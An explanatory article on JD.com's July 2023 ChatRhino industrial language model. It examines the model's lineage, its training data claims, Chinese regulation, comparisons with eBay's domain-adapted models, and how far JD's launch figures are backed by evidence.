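# JD.com's July 2023 launch of the ChatRhino (言犀) industrial large language model

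## What did JD.com announce in July 2023, and what led up to it?

On 13 July 2023, the Chinese retailer JD.com presented a large language model called ChatRhino (Yanxi, 言犀, in Chinese) at its annual technology summit, JDDiscovery, in Beijing. The company described ChatRhino as an "industrial" model, for work inside businesses such as shops, warehouses, banks and clinics. JD planned to open it to corporate customers in 2024 and did not offer it to the public as a chatbot.

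Bloomberg's *JD.com Joins China's AI Race With a Model for Enterprise Use* (2023) ranked JD as China's second-largest e-commerce platform. JD lets other merchants sell on its site, but it also buys goods from suppliers, sells them directly to shoppers and delivers them from its own warehouses. It also has businesses in logistics, health care, finance and cloud computing, the last of which is called JD Cloud. *JD.com Announces Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results, and Annual Dividend* (2026) reported net revenues of RMB1,309.1 billion (US$187.2 billion) for 2025.

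A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to generate longer text. The same ability can be used to answer questions or sort messages by topic. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little to improve the predictions. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size, and JD said ChatRhino had 100 billion.

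Developers usually start by pre-training such a model on broad text, which takes most of the computing power. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples from one task or trade, such as medical consultations. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, and its cost recurs with every question. A company looking for an industrial model would prefer one that someone else has already paid to pre-train and that is cheap to fine-tune and run.

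### The Yanxi platform and ChatJD

JD used the name Yanxi before it launched the model. It had developed a customer-service chatbot into the Yanxi platform, a conversational AI service that helps shoppers before, during and after a purchase. According to *JD.Com to Release New Generation of ChatJD in 2023, VP Says* (Lu, 2023), the platform was set up by He Xiaodong, a specialist in conversational AI who joined JD in 2018. Lu put its users in April 2023 at 580 million consumers, 880 financial institutions, 1,821 large companies and nearly two million smaller firms. The platform also had uses largely unrelated to shopping. Finet (2023), a Hong Kong financial news site, reported that it answered calls to a government hotline in the city of Datong and, at nine each morning, telephoned nearly 5,000 elderly people living alone in a district of Tianjin.

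JD then gave the new model the same Chinese name as the older platform, which makes the coverage easy to misread. Six days after the summit, *MaaS track,JD launched the big model of Yan Xi* (Zeng and 张, 2023) reported that Yanxi's "intelligent service" was already used in hotlines and banks. This almost certainly refers to the older platform, so it is not evidence that anyone outside JD was using the language model.

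OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and JD responded publicly the following February. JD first said it would build some of ChatGPT's methods into its own products, Reuters reported in *China's JD.com plans to integrate ChatGPT methods into its product services*. Two days later, on Friday 10 February, JD Cloud announced ChatJD, an "industrial version" of ChatGPT for other businesses. Fan (2023) reported in *Tech giants announce plans for AI ChatGPT products* that JD would base it on the Yanxi platform.

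JD's case for ChatJD began from a weakness it saw in ChatGPT. The chatbot was fluent and versatile, the company argued, but not reliable or accurate enough for wide use in business, mainly because it lacked knowledge of particular trades. The Paypers' *JD.com to launch industrial version of ChatGPT* set out the remedy, which JD called the "125" plan:

- One platform, for human-computer dialogue, with a model whose parameters JD estimated in the hundreds of billions.
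- Two fields, retail and finance, in which JD Cloud claimed more than ten years of practice.
- Five applications: generating content, holding a dialogue, working out what a user wants, extracting information, and classifying the emotion in a message.

JD listed what it already had in the two fields: more than 3,000 "intents" (things a customer may want when writing in), 30 million question-and-answer items, and a knowledge graph (a structured store of facts) covering over 10 million products. Older chatbots rely on this kind of material, matching each message to a known intent and looking up a reply. JD could still only estimate what the large model at the centre of its plan would be like. It also expected a "flywheel" effect, in which using the model in an industry would produce data to improve it, and the improved model would then be used more widely.

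It is doubtful that JD launched anything in February. Reuters' *China's JD.Com will launch ChatGPT-like product called ChatJD* (2023) described the launch as still to come, and TechNode, a site covering Chinese technology, wrote that it would come "soon". Lu wrote that JD Cloud had already launched ChatJD and dated the announcement to 15 February, but in the same article JD Cloud explains that Yanxi "will launch" it.

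Two months later, on 8 April, He spoke at an AI summit. According to Lu, He said that JD would release a new generation of ChatJD within the year, with a focus on text, voice, dialogue and digital humans (computer-generated presenters). Lu's account implies an earlier generation, but China Banking News reported the same speech as a promise to release ChatJD itself. According to Inside Retail, He also said that the project would serve businesses more than consumers.

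JD seems never to have released ChatJD as a separate product. *JD.com Introduces ChatRhino* (Wang and Yang, 2023), the company's launch statement, traces the new model back to two smaller ones, K-PLUG of 2021 and Vega of 2022, and does not mention ChatJD. That July, *JD.com (NASDAQ:JD) Unveils New AI Tool for Enterprise Use*, from the investor site TipRanks, mentioned both names but described ChatJD only as a plan from earlier in the year. Still, both projects used the Yanxi name, involved He Xiaodong and were aimed at business customers, and ChatRhino's release date fits the April promise. Their sizes may also match, since Finet gave ChatRhino's as 千億級, "in the hundred-billion class", which translators can easily turn into "hundreds of billions". ChatJD most likely became ChatRhino under a new name, though the launch statement does not confirm it.

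### The summit of 13 July

JD held JDDiscovery that year together with JD Cloud's summit. The main speakers were Sandy Xu (Xu Ran), who had become chief executive in May; Cao Peng, who chaired JD's technology committee and ran JD Cloud; and He Xiaodong, by then director of the JD Explore Academy, the company's research institute.

JD announced the model with a set of related products. The most important for customers was the ChatRhino AI Developing and Computing Platform, which offered more than 100 training and inference tools that a company could use to adapt a general model to its own trade. JD opened pre-registration that day and expected to launch the platform in August, according to TechNode's *JD debuts big model Yanxi, official launch expected in August* (2023). The platform sat on top of JD's cloud products. Vearch is a vector database, which stores items as lists of numbers so that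 a program can find the passages closest in meaning to a question and pass them to the model. Cloud Ship is an operating system for running several clouds together, Cloud Ocean is a storage system, and Jing Gang divides physical servers into virtual ones. JD called this a complete toolchain for large models. A good part of it was existing cloud software in a new grouping, since Wang and Yang described Cloud Ship as an upgrade and said Vearch already had more than 100 corporate users.

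JD Health presented Jingyi Qianxun, a medical model based on ChatRhino and intended to support remote consultations. JD Logistics showed a new version of Jinghui, its software for forecasting sales and planning stock, which now uses ChatRhino. JD also demonstrated a tool that assembles a marketing campaign from a conversation and another that makes a set of advertising images from one product photograph. In a pre-recorded video, a robotic arm poured a glass of water at He's request.

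He set out the timetable, in three steps:

1. By July 2023, JD had built a generative model from practice in its own businesses.
2. By the end of 2023, it would improve the model in highly complex industrial settings and turn it into robust services.
3. In early 2024, it would open the model's capabilities fully for "serious commercial applications".

Bloomberg and Fan (2023), in *JD enters China's AI race*, both gave a slightly wider window for the last date, with corporate clients getting access in the first half of 2024. The timing of the first step is also unclear. TechNode reported that Xu told the summit ChatRhino had already shown "clear practical results" inside JD, in customer service, code writing and product recommendations. Fan, however, wrote that JD would deploy the model in its core businesses in the second half of 2023. Both can be right if Xu was describing trials or early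 deployments.

When JD.com launched the model on 13 July, outside companies could register for a developer platform due in August, but they would have to wait until 2024 for full commercial use.

### What JD meant by "industrial"

Cao told the audience that large models should be more than "toys for chatting, writing poetry, or painting", and Bloomberg quoted him as wanting the model to "create enterprise value". Xu made a similar point. In the English version given by China Economic Review's *JD.com unveils LLM ChatRhino*, the value of LLMs "will be realised through industrial applications". In Finet's stronger Chinese wording, it is certainly in industrial use that large models truly realise their value.

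This repeated the February argument, with less emphasis on ChatGPT's faults and more on JD's assets. Cao restated the flywheel by saying that the supply chain trains industrial models, which then use the supply chain to reach deep into industries. The claim is that data from JD's own operations, which JD said made up 30% of the training mix, makes a model better at business tasks, and that a model that works for JD will also work for other companies. JD called the second part "industry generalization". Much of the commercial case depends on it, but JD's experience of its own warehouses does not establish it.

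"Industrial" is also a slightly misleading translation. The Chinese word, 产业, covers any line of business, so an industrial model in JD's sense need not involve factories. Accounts differ on which lines of business JD had in mind. Wang and Yang listed retail, logistics, finance, health and "city". Finet listed government services instead of "city", and Inside Retail's *With ChatRhino, Chinese e-commerce giant JD.com aims to bring AI to retail* (2023) listed urban planning. All three terms may refer to software for local governments, which JD was already selling in the form of hotlines. TechNode listed retail, finance, education and government, but not logistics or health. Only retail and finance appear in all four lists, and those were the two fields of the ChatJD plan.

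### Rivals and rules

Many Chinese LLMs already existed when JD launched ChatRhino. Baidu, the search company, had released its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March, and Alibaba, JD's larger rival in e-commerce, had opened Tongyi Qianwen for testing on 7 April. Fan cited a state research institute's count of at least 79 Chinese LLMs as of May. Li and Baptista's *China launched 79 AI large language models since 2020* breaks that figure down by year: 2 models in 2020, 30 in 2021, 28 in 2022 and 19 in the first months of 2023. Most of them were therefore older than ChatGPT, so Fan's description of them as its rivals is too generous.

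Baidu and Alibaba's lead was also smaller than the dates suggest. Their tools were still in trials and not open to the general public in the week of JD's summit, Fortune (2023) reported, and experts believed the companies were waiting for the government's final rules. The first eight approved models did not reach the public until August, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China.

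Those rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, came out on the day of the summit. Seven government bodies, led by the internet regulator, had signed them on 10 July and issued them on 13 July, as Reuters' *China publishes interim rules on generative AI* reported. The rules were to take effect on 15 August. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people would have to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

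The important provision for JD is Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023; English translation in AGORA). Under it, the Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop or use the technology without providing such a service to the public. A model for business customers may therefore fall outside the Measures, and JD could keep building and using ChatRhino internally without waiting for approval.

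However, the exemption depends on how a company uses the model, and selling only to businesses does not secure it. Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who offers generative AI services, including through a programmable interface, which is the usual way for one company to build another's model into its own product. The article does not define "the public". On a plain reading, a retailer that used ChatRhino to plan its stock would be exempt, but one that used it to write replies to shoppers would probably be offering a service to the public, and JD might count as a provider as well. Among the uses Xu described at the summit, code writing looks safely exempt, but customer service does not.

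## What was ChatRhino made of, and does supply-chain data make a better model?

JD disclosed very little about how it built ChatRhino beyond the parameter count and the 30% share of training data that was its own. Wang and Yang described the other 70% only as "generalized data". He Xiaodong repeated the split in July 2024. *JD.com handed in a great performance* (Liu, 2024) reports that he described the 70% as public data and the 30% as "training base data" that JD had accumulated over years in retail, logistics, finance and health. He argued that the 30% gave the model a deeper understanding of industry.

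JD does not appear to have published a technical report on ChatRhino. Such reports usually set out a model's design, data and test results. JD's report on a later model, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), gives a total of 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from four main sources, none of them identified as JD's business data. For ChatRhino, the launch material leaves out:

- The total amount of training text. Without it, 30% could be any quantity.
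- The unit. JD could have measured the shares in tokens, documents or bytes. Finet reported that JD also used tens of thousands of hours of real-world data with background noise and dialects, and it is unclear whether these hours count towards the 30%.
- The architecture. JD called the model generative, so it could write text, but did not say whether all its parameters work on every token. In a "mixture-of-experts" design only a fraction do, which makes the model much cheaper to run than its size suggests.
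- The stage at which the 30% entered. "Training base data" suggests pre-training, but the phrase comes from a translated article. Fine-tuning uses far less text, so 30% of a fine-tuning set would be a much smaller claim.
- The handling of customer data.

The last omission matters because orders, chats and medical consultations contain personal information. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) call privacy a core challenge in *面向数智商务的大模型垂域化关键技术研究*, a review of specialised models for digital commerce. They discuss federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, and note that such protections usually require extra computing power. Wang and Yang wrote that ChatRhino "ensures secure usage for clients" on and off the cloud, but that promise covers businesses using the finished model and does not establish whether JD removed shoppers' names, addresses and symptoms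 before training.

### How much data would a 30% share take?

A developer that is short of text from its own trade can train on the same text more than once. The number of passes is:

passes = 0.3 × total training tokens ÷ domain tokens available

If JD trained ChatRhino on a trillion tokens, a hypothetical figure, the 30% share would be 300 billion tokens. JD has published the size of one relevant collection, which it used to train K-PLUG, ChatRhino's 2021 forerunner. *K-PLUG* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports about 25 million product descriptions from JD's site, averaging 405 tokens each, or roughly 10 billion Chinese characters in all. If each character counts as one token, JD would have had to go through that collection 30 times to reach 300 billion. K-PLUG's own training took at most 10 passes. Each repetition helps less, because the model increasingly memorises the descriptions.

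JD had more than product descriptions by 2023. Customer-service chats are an obvious addition, but they are short. JDDC, a dataset of JD's chats that Xu and colleagues used for testing, contains about a million conversations and 20 million messages. At an average of 7.4 tokens per message, that is only about 150 million tokens. Filling the 300 billion tokens without repetition would take around 40 billion such messages.

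Wang and Yang wrote that the model could accumulate "tens of billions" of pieces of high-quality interactive data a year. If each is a chat message, JD could fill a 30% share of a trillion tokens from one or a few years of business, but not if most are clicks and orders, which contain hardly any text. The 30% share is therefore plausible, but only with a lot of repetition or a lot of material besides product descriptions.

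### K-PLUG, Vega and the size labels

JD presented ChatRhino as the third in a line of models, each ten times larger than the last. Finet gave the sizes in Chinese as 十億級 (billion-class), 百億級 (ten-billion-class) and 千億級 (hundred-billion-class). The final character means "class" or "level", so each label gives only an order of magnitude. The English launch statement called ChatRhino "a 100-billion-parameter model", which sounds more exact than the Chinese.

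| Model | JD's label | Size in the published paper | Published training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-PLUG (2021) | 1 billion | about 0.1 billion, before embeddings (calculated) | 10 billion characters of JD product descriptions |
| Vega v2 (2022) | 10 billion | 6 billion | about 160 GB of public English text |
| ChatRhino (2023) | 100 billion | no paper found | 70% general, 30% from JD, total unknown |

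The published K-PLUG model works out to about a tenth of the size that JD claimed for it. Xu and colleagues describe a network with six encoder layers, which read the input, and six decoder layers, which write the output, all 768 numbers wide. They do not state the width of the feed-forward part of each layer, but the usual choice is four times 768. With that width, an encoder layer has 12 × 768² parameters, or 7.1 million. A decoder layer has 16 × 768², or 9.4 million, because it contains a second attention block that looks back at the input. Six of each make 99 million parameters, and the embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, would probably add some tens of millions.

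JD may have built a larger version of K-PLUG for its own use. Finet reported that K-PLUG wrote product copy for more than 2,000 categories on JD's site, while the paper's training data covered 40. But the difference could equally come from counting categories more finely, and JD does not seem to have documented a larger model.

The label for Vega is a fair rounding. JD's researchers described two versions, both built with university partners. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports 1.3 billion parameters for the first, which a JD press release (Yan, 2022) had described as "billions". *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) reports 6 billion for the second. If JD rounded ChatRhino's size the same way, the true figure could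 be closer to 60 billion than 100 billion.

In October 2022, Vega v2 topped SuperGLUE, a set of eight English language-understanding tasks, with an average score of 91.3. The human baseline was 89.8, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored 90.4. The researchers concluded that making models arbitrarily larger might not be cost-effective, but JD.com soon advertised its next model by its size.

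However, Vega does not support JD's claim about JD's own data. The researchers list Wikipedia, books, news and other public English text as the training material for both versions, and nothing from JD. Vega was also an encoder-only model, a design suited to classifying and scoring text, whereas ChatRhino had to generate text. K-PLUG and Vega came from different groups inside JD and had no authors in common. K-PLUG, Vega and ChatRhino look more like products of the company's accumulated experience than successive versions of one model.

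### JD's own test of its data

K-PLUG is the nearest published evidence from JD that its data makes a better model. Xu and colleagues trained the same network in three ways, then fine-tuned each version on the same tasks:

- C-PLUG learned from CLUE, a general Chinese collection of about 30 gigabytes.
- E-PLUG learned from JD's product descriptions, with the same two training exercises as C-PLUG.
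- K-PLUG learned from JD's product descriptions with five exercises designed around product knowledge.

Comparing C-PLUG with E-PLUG shows the effect of the training text, and comparing E-PLUG with K-PLUG shows the effect of the training exercises, called objectives.

The two general objectives both involve filling gaps. In one, researchers hide 15% of the tokens and the model predicts them. In the other, they hide a continuous stretch amounting to 30% of the text and the model restores it. K-PLUG kept both objectives but hid words about product attributes and selling points first. It also added three: finding where a description moves from one aspect of a product to another, assigning the product to one of 40 categories, and writing a short summary of each aspect. In the summary task, the model might read a passage about a refrigerator's air outlets, which reduce water loss, and have to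 produce "crisper drawer with vent window".

| Test | C-PLUG | E-PLUG | K-PLUG | Gain from JD text | Gain from objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute extraction (F1) | 93.02 | 93.20 | 95.97 | 0.18 | 2.77 |
| Choosing a reply, ECD (% correct) | 62.7 | 65.8 | 73.5 | 3.1 | 7.7 |
| Writing a reply, JDDC (BLEU) | 16.75 | 17.12 | 17.80 | 0.37 | 0.68 |

Attribute extraction means finding attributes in text, such as the colour "bright yellow" in "a bright yellow collar". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it finds). In the ECD test, the model picks the true reply to a customer from ten candidates, so guessing would score 10%. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the model's reply shares with the one staff gave. It is crude because a good reply can use different words.

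The F1 score the paper reports for K-PLUG is probably a little too high. The reported precision of 93.58 and recall of 97.92 give an F1 of 95.70, which is consistent with the 2.51% improvement over E-PLUG that Xu and colleagues report. With the lower score, the objectives would still account for nearly all of the gain.

One likely reason JD's text helped so little by itself is that most words in a product description are ordinary ones that a model can predict from their neighbours, so filling random gaps teaches it little about products. Fine-tuning also narrowed the difference. Every version was fine-tuned on around 71,000 labelled examples for attribute extraction and at least a million for each dialogue task, so C-PLUG had plenty of data from which to learn about shopping before the test. Some of the new objectives also resemble the tests. Marking the boundaries between aspects, for example,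 is quite similar to marking where an attribute is.

The objectives also used category labels, aspect summaries and a database of product attributes. All of this came from JD's platform, and E-PLUG did not get it in usable form. The experiment therefore supports JD's case more than the small gain from text suggests. JD's structured knowledge of its products seems to have helped more than the volume of its text. If ChatRhino only learned to predict the next token in business documents, it may have missed much of this benefit. The pattern has exceptions, such as clothing summaries, where JD's text raised ROUGE-1 (another measure of word overlap) by 0.88 points and the objectives added only 0.39.

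The ECD result is the most encouraging for JD's claim of "industry generalization", since training on JD's products helped a model handle conversations from another Chinese shopping site. The test was still within online retail, so it offers no evidence about hospitals or banks.

This is weak evidence about ChatRhino. K-PLUG had roughly a thousandth of the parameters that JD later claimed for ChatRhino, and a small model has little general knowledge. A large model has already learned a lot about refrigerators and shirts from the public web, so the same product descriptions may add less. Xu and colleagues also did not test a mixture. They trained C-PLUG only on general text and E-PLUG only on text from JD, so their results do not show how well a 70/30 mix would work.

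### What eBay found with larger models

The American marketplace eBay has published more useful experiments. It first trained models of up to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 3 trillion tokens of general and e-commerce text. *LiLiuM* (Herold, Kozielski and colleagues, 2024) reports that these models roughly matched Meta's LLaMA-2 on English understanding and beat it on tasks typical of eBay's business. A vocabulary designed for e-commerce also let them generate text up to 34% faster.

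eBay then tried adapting an existing model. Herold, Kozielski and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation of Foundation LLMs for e-Commerce*, continued the pre-training of Meta's Llama 3.1 on another trillion tokens, half of them about commerce. eBay's listings and reviews made up about 80% of the commerce half, or some 400 billion tokens, possibly with repeats. This makes JD's hypothetical 300 billion look more attainable.

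Before the full run, the researchers compared different mixes on a smaller scale, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 and about 30 billion tokens. The scores are averages over English tests:

| Share of commerce text | Commerce score | General score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.9 | 44.1 |
| 10% | 55.6 | 43.2 |
| 25% | 56.7 | 43.1 |
| 50% | 57.5 | 43.3 |
| 75% | 57.6 | 43.2 |

Most of the gain came from the first 10% share of commerce text, only about 3 billion tokens. Going from 25% to 50% added less than a point. JD's 30% falls within that range, so the choice looks sensible but hardly decisive. Adding more data also brought diminishing returns. With a trillion tokens at a 50% share, the commerce score rose only to 59.9, while the general score fell to 42.0.

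The comparison with JD is imperfect because eBay started from a finished general model. A company training from scratch on a fixed training budget gives up a token of general text for every token of its own data, so it could lose more general ability than eBay's figures suggest.

In the full run, specialised training also raised scores on eBay's five English commerce tests more than extra size did. The tests include predicting a product's attributes and recognising its selling price. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 46.2 before adaptation and 58.9 after it, while the 70-billion-parameter version went from 53.1 to 65.2. The small adapted model beat the large unadapted one on all five tests. Specialised training added 12.7 points to the small model's average, compared with 6.9 points from making the general model almost nine times larger.

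The small model lost more general ability than the large one. On a set of harder general tests, its score fell by more than a quarter, from 17.2 to 12.6, while the large model's fell only from 29.7 to 28.7. Herold and colleagues suggest that a larger model can absorb new material with less forgetting, which would favour ChatRhino if it did have about 100 billion parameters. They also found that averaging the parameters of the original and adapted models gives a nearly linear trade-off between general and commerce scores, so a company can choose its balance after training.

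These results are good evidence that a retailer's data improves a model at that retailer's tasks, but weaker evidence about other companies. eBay built the tests around its own kind of listings, and one requires the model to give the most common values of an attribute in a given category. A model trained on eBay's catalogue should do better at this than one that wasn't. The researchers also tested only base models, before any training to follow instructions. General models have improved a lot since Llama 3.1, so the gap may be much smaller today.

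*JD Oxygen AI Item Center (Oxygen AIIC) V1* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that organises information on tens of billions of product listings. In the paper, JD's engineers still report that general-purpose models often miss the concepts, standards and new terms of e-commerce, and that calling large models directly would cost too much and fall short on quality. Their solution differs from the one JD advertised in 2023. For the part of the system that discovers new product concepts, they used strong models with hundreds of billions of parameters to label examples, then fine-tuned a dedicated model on those examples.

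They also kept the catalogue of product concepts outside the model's parameters, where the system can search it and JD can update it without retraining. For a shop whose products and vocabulary change daily, this is a serious alternative to pre-training on supply-chain data, because JD's data remains valuable without the model having to memorise it.

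## What did JD say ChatRhino could do, and what evidence did it give?

Most of JD's launch figures measure how much time or money a job takes, and hardly any measure the quality of ChatRhino's answers. Several describe something other than the model, such as a computing cluster from 2021 or a telephone hotline that had been running for two years. The figures below come from Wang and Yang, except the two on city services, which Finet reported.

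| Field | JD's claim | Compared with | What the claim describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | One or two engineers adapt a model to medicine in minutes | More than ten scientists, one week | Development platform |
| Finance | A marketing campaign in fewer than 50 interactions | More than 2,000 | Marketing tool |
| Retail | A set of product images in half a day, 90% cheaper | Seven days; old cost not given | Image tool |
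| Logistics | "Greatly improved" forecasting and stock planning | No figure | Jinghui 3.0 |
| City services | 100% of hotline calls answered in Datong | No figure | Older Yanxi platform |
| City services | Daily calls to nearly 5,000 elderly people in Tianjin | No figure | Probably the older Yanxi platform |
| Computing | Inference 80% or 90% cheaper | No baseline | Platform tools, Vearch, Tianqin α |

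### Health

TechNode quoted the company as saying that JD Health's medical model, Jingyi Qianxun ("asking doctors thousands of times"), was capable of "quickly adapting and learning from various healthcare scenarios". JD's figure, however, is about how quickly its engineers could make such a model. Ten scientists working a 40-hour week put in 400 hours, so if one or two engineers could do the job in less than an hour, that would cut the working hours several hundredfold.

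The computing alone could take only minutes. Training needs roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so training 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of medical text (a hypothetical amount) would take 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A hundred Nvidia A100 chips, each performing about 125 trillion operations a second in practice, would finish in about eight minutes. But someone must also collect and clean the medical text, and doctors should check the model's answers. This work probably filled much of the scientists' week. If JD's "minutes" exclude it, JD compared the time for a whole project with the time for one of its steps.

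At the launch, JD gave no exam scores for Jingyi Qianxun and no comparison of its advice with doctors' advice. These gaps are more serious than the missing baseline because the model was meant to support remote consultations. JD Health was still building products on the model in January 2025, according to *JD Health Introduces Groundbreaking LLM-Powered Suite for Comprehensive Online and In-Hospital Healthcare* (2025).

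### Finance and retail

With the finance tool, a user describes a marketing campaign in conversation, and the software plans it, assigns staff, sets up web pages and writes the copy. JD said that one person could now do work that had needed product managers, developers, designers and analysts, and that output could potentially rise a hundredfold. The cut from 2,000 interactions to 50 is 40-fold, which falls short of a hundredfold unless JD was also counting the smaller number of people. JD also did not define an interaction, and some take longer than others, as reading a draft campaign does compared with clicking a button.

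The retail claim, a cut from seven days to half a day and a 90% saving in cost, is easier to believe. Image generators could already put a photographed product into a new scene in 2023, which avoids the cost and delay of a photo shoot. It is less clear how much of this ChatRhino did. Cao Peng told Inside Retail that the tool combined product data with ChatRhino's ability to understand a product's characteristics. Most likely ChatRhino interpreted the product information and wrote the copy, while a separate model made the pictures. One of the first users, J.Zao, is JD's own brand, so its use of the tool does not show how it worked for outside merchants.

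Inside Retail also reported that JD's digital presenters had appeared in more than 4,000 livestreaming rooms and generated over RMB800 million in gross merchandise value (GMV), the total value of goods ordered, or about RMB200,000 per room. This was the total to date, published in the month of the launch, so most of those orders probably came before ChatRhino. Some shoppers would also have bought the same goods from a human presenter.

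Finet relayed one comparison with ChatGPT, a claim that the 2021 model K-PLUG wrote product copy clearly better suited to merchants' needs. Finet gave no score, and the comparison did not involve ChatRhino.

### Did ChatRhino forecast sales?

Wang and Yang wrote that ChatRhino's support had greatly improved Jinghui's sales forecasting, stock management and replenishment. They did not report the forecast error (the gap between predicted and actual sales) before or after the change. They also described an interactive "control tower" that helps users find supply chain problems and suggests solutions.

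It is doubtful that ChatRhino made the forecasts itself. A sales forecast is mostly a calculation from past sales, prices and promotion dates, and a model trained to predict text has no obvious advantage at it. JD also had specialised methods for planning stock. Hu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Supercharged by Advanced Analytics, JD.com Attains Agility, Resilience, and Shared Value*, describe an inventory system based on dynamic programming, which breaks a long series of decisions into single ones. In a simple version, the program considers each day and each possible stock level, and chooses the order size that minimises:

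cost today + expected cost from tomorrow onwards

Today's cost includes storing unsold goods and losing sales when a product runs out. The program finds the second term by working backwards from the last day. None of these steps requires a language model.

A language model could still help indirectly. For a new product with no sales history, it can use the product's description to find similar older products whose sales give some guidance. Finet reported that Vega, the 2022 model, already served JD Logistics' supply chain data platform, which appears to be Jinghui. Vega's design suited this kind of matching but not conversation, so ChatRhino's main addition was probably the conversational interface. JD has since made a more direct claim for a different system. *From Tokens to AI-Powered Shopping* (2026) says that JD Logistics uses MetaBrain 3.0, which it calls a logistics LLM, to forecast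 regional order volumes.

### The hotline and the morning calls

The Datong result predates ChatRhino by more than two years. *JD Enables Datong Residents Service Hotline with AI* (Wang, 2021) reported the same 100% pick-up rate in March 2021, a month after the hotline's official launch. The hotline could take up to 7,000 calls a day, compared with a previous peak of 4,000. *JDT Representative on National TV* (Ling Cao, 2021) gave similar volumes and dated the upgrade to 2020.

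Answering every call is also fairly easy for an automated line. A robot picks up first and passes the caller to a person if necessary, so a 100% rate requires enough capacity but is little evidence of how good the answers were. Finet added that the system opened a work order, sent it to the right department, tracked it and called the resident back. This sounds more useful, but Finet did not report how many problems the departments solved.

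The Tianjin calls are harder to date. Yang (2022), in *Six Ways JD.com Supports Its Elderly Shoppers*, described a care system that JD Cloud developed with the same district, Hexi. It included a database of elderly residents and an emergency button, but Yang did not mention daily calls, so JD may have added them later. In any case, software can use speech recognition and a short script to ask people whether they are well. Finet did not report how many emergencies the calls detected.

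The same problem affects Xu's statement that ChatRhino had improved customer service inside JD. *JD Attends Big Data Expo in Guizhou* (Ling Cao, 2021) quoted Tao Mei, a JD research head, as saying in May 2021 that JD's chatbot already handled over 90% of queries in its supply chain services. JD published no before-and-after figures at the launch to show what ChatRhino added.

### Vearch, Tianqin α and cheaper inference

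JD quoted a 90% saving on inference from the development platform's optimisation tools, 80% from Vearch and 90% from Tianqin α. It stated no baselines, and the savings could easily overlap, for instance if JD measured its software tools on the Tianqin α cluster. Multiplying them to get a 500-fold reduction in cost (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 of the original) would be valid only if each saving applied to the cost left after the others.

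A 90% saving is believable if the starting point was poorly optimised. One common method is quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. At 16 bits each, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, so they need at least three chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 4 bits they take up 50 gigabytes and fit on one chip, usually with some loss of accuracy. Another is batching, in which a chip loads the parameters once and uses them to process many customers' questions together. A company can also train a small model to imitate the large one and have the small model answer the easy questions. JD did not say which methods it used or whether they made the answers worse.

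Tianqin α is a computing cluster in Chongqing that JD set up in 2021. JD called it China's first large cluster to use SuperPOD, Nvidia's design for linking many servers to work on one job. JD said it made inference 6.2 times faster and 90% cheaper. If the cluster cost the same per hour as the old hardware, that speed would reduce the cost of an answer by 84% (1 − 1/6.2), so a 90% saving would also require each hour to be 38% cheaper. This is possible, but JD did not identify the old hardware or the model it tested. Since the cluster is older than ChatRhino, the test may have used a smaller model.

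A vector database such as Vearch lets a language model draw on documents that it did not learn in training. For a shop's customer service, it would work roughly like this:

1. A separate model turns each passage in the shop's manuals and policies into a list of numbers, called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. When a customer asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector.
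3. The database finds the stored vectors closest to it. Checking billions one by one would take too long, so it searches only the most promising groups and occasionally misses the best match.
4. A program adds the matching passages to the question, and the language model writes an answer from them.

Looking up passages this way may save money, because a small model given the right passage can sometimes replace a large one without it. The program can also reuse an old answer when a new question is nearly the same. However, JD's explanation of its 80% saving is confusing. Wang and Yang wrote that JD had used Vearch for "large-scale pre-training of models, reducing inference costs by 80%", but pre-training and inference are separate stages. The English text may have merged two claims.

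JD also said Vearch could search tens of billions of items within milliseconds, with 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. These figures are useful to a customer choosing a database, but they don't measure whether Vearch finds the right passages.

Customers can use the development platform without choosing ChatRhino, so demand for the platform is weak evidence of demand for the model. By February 2025 the platform could tune other companies' models as well as JD's, and JD Cloud was letting businesses build directly on models such as DeepSeek, according to TechNode's *JD Cloud unveils AI advancements at 2025 Cloud City Conference* (2025).

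### Generalisation and security

Finet repeated JD's claim that ChatRhino had "stronger generalisation" and "more security safeguards" than general models. In machine learning, generalisation means doing well on material unlike the training examples. JD mostly used the word to mean applying the model across different industries, and it offered no test of ChatRhino on an industry absent from its training data.

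The tens of thousands of hours of noisy and dialect speech support a narrower claim about speech recognition. Finet called this real-world data, but also explained that JD made noisy or dialect versions of ordinary sentences to feed to the model, so at least some of it was artificial. Training on such data is a standard way to make a speech system more robust. It should help with a caller on a busy street, but would not help a retail model understand a bank's lending rules. JD's hotline software could already recognise Datong's dialects by 2021. JD did not publish a comparison of error rates on noisy calls with and without the extra training.

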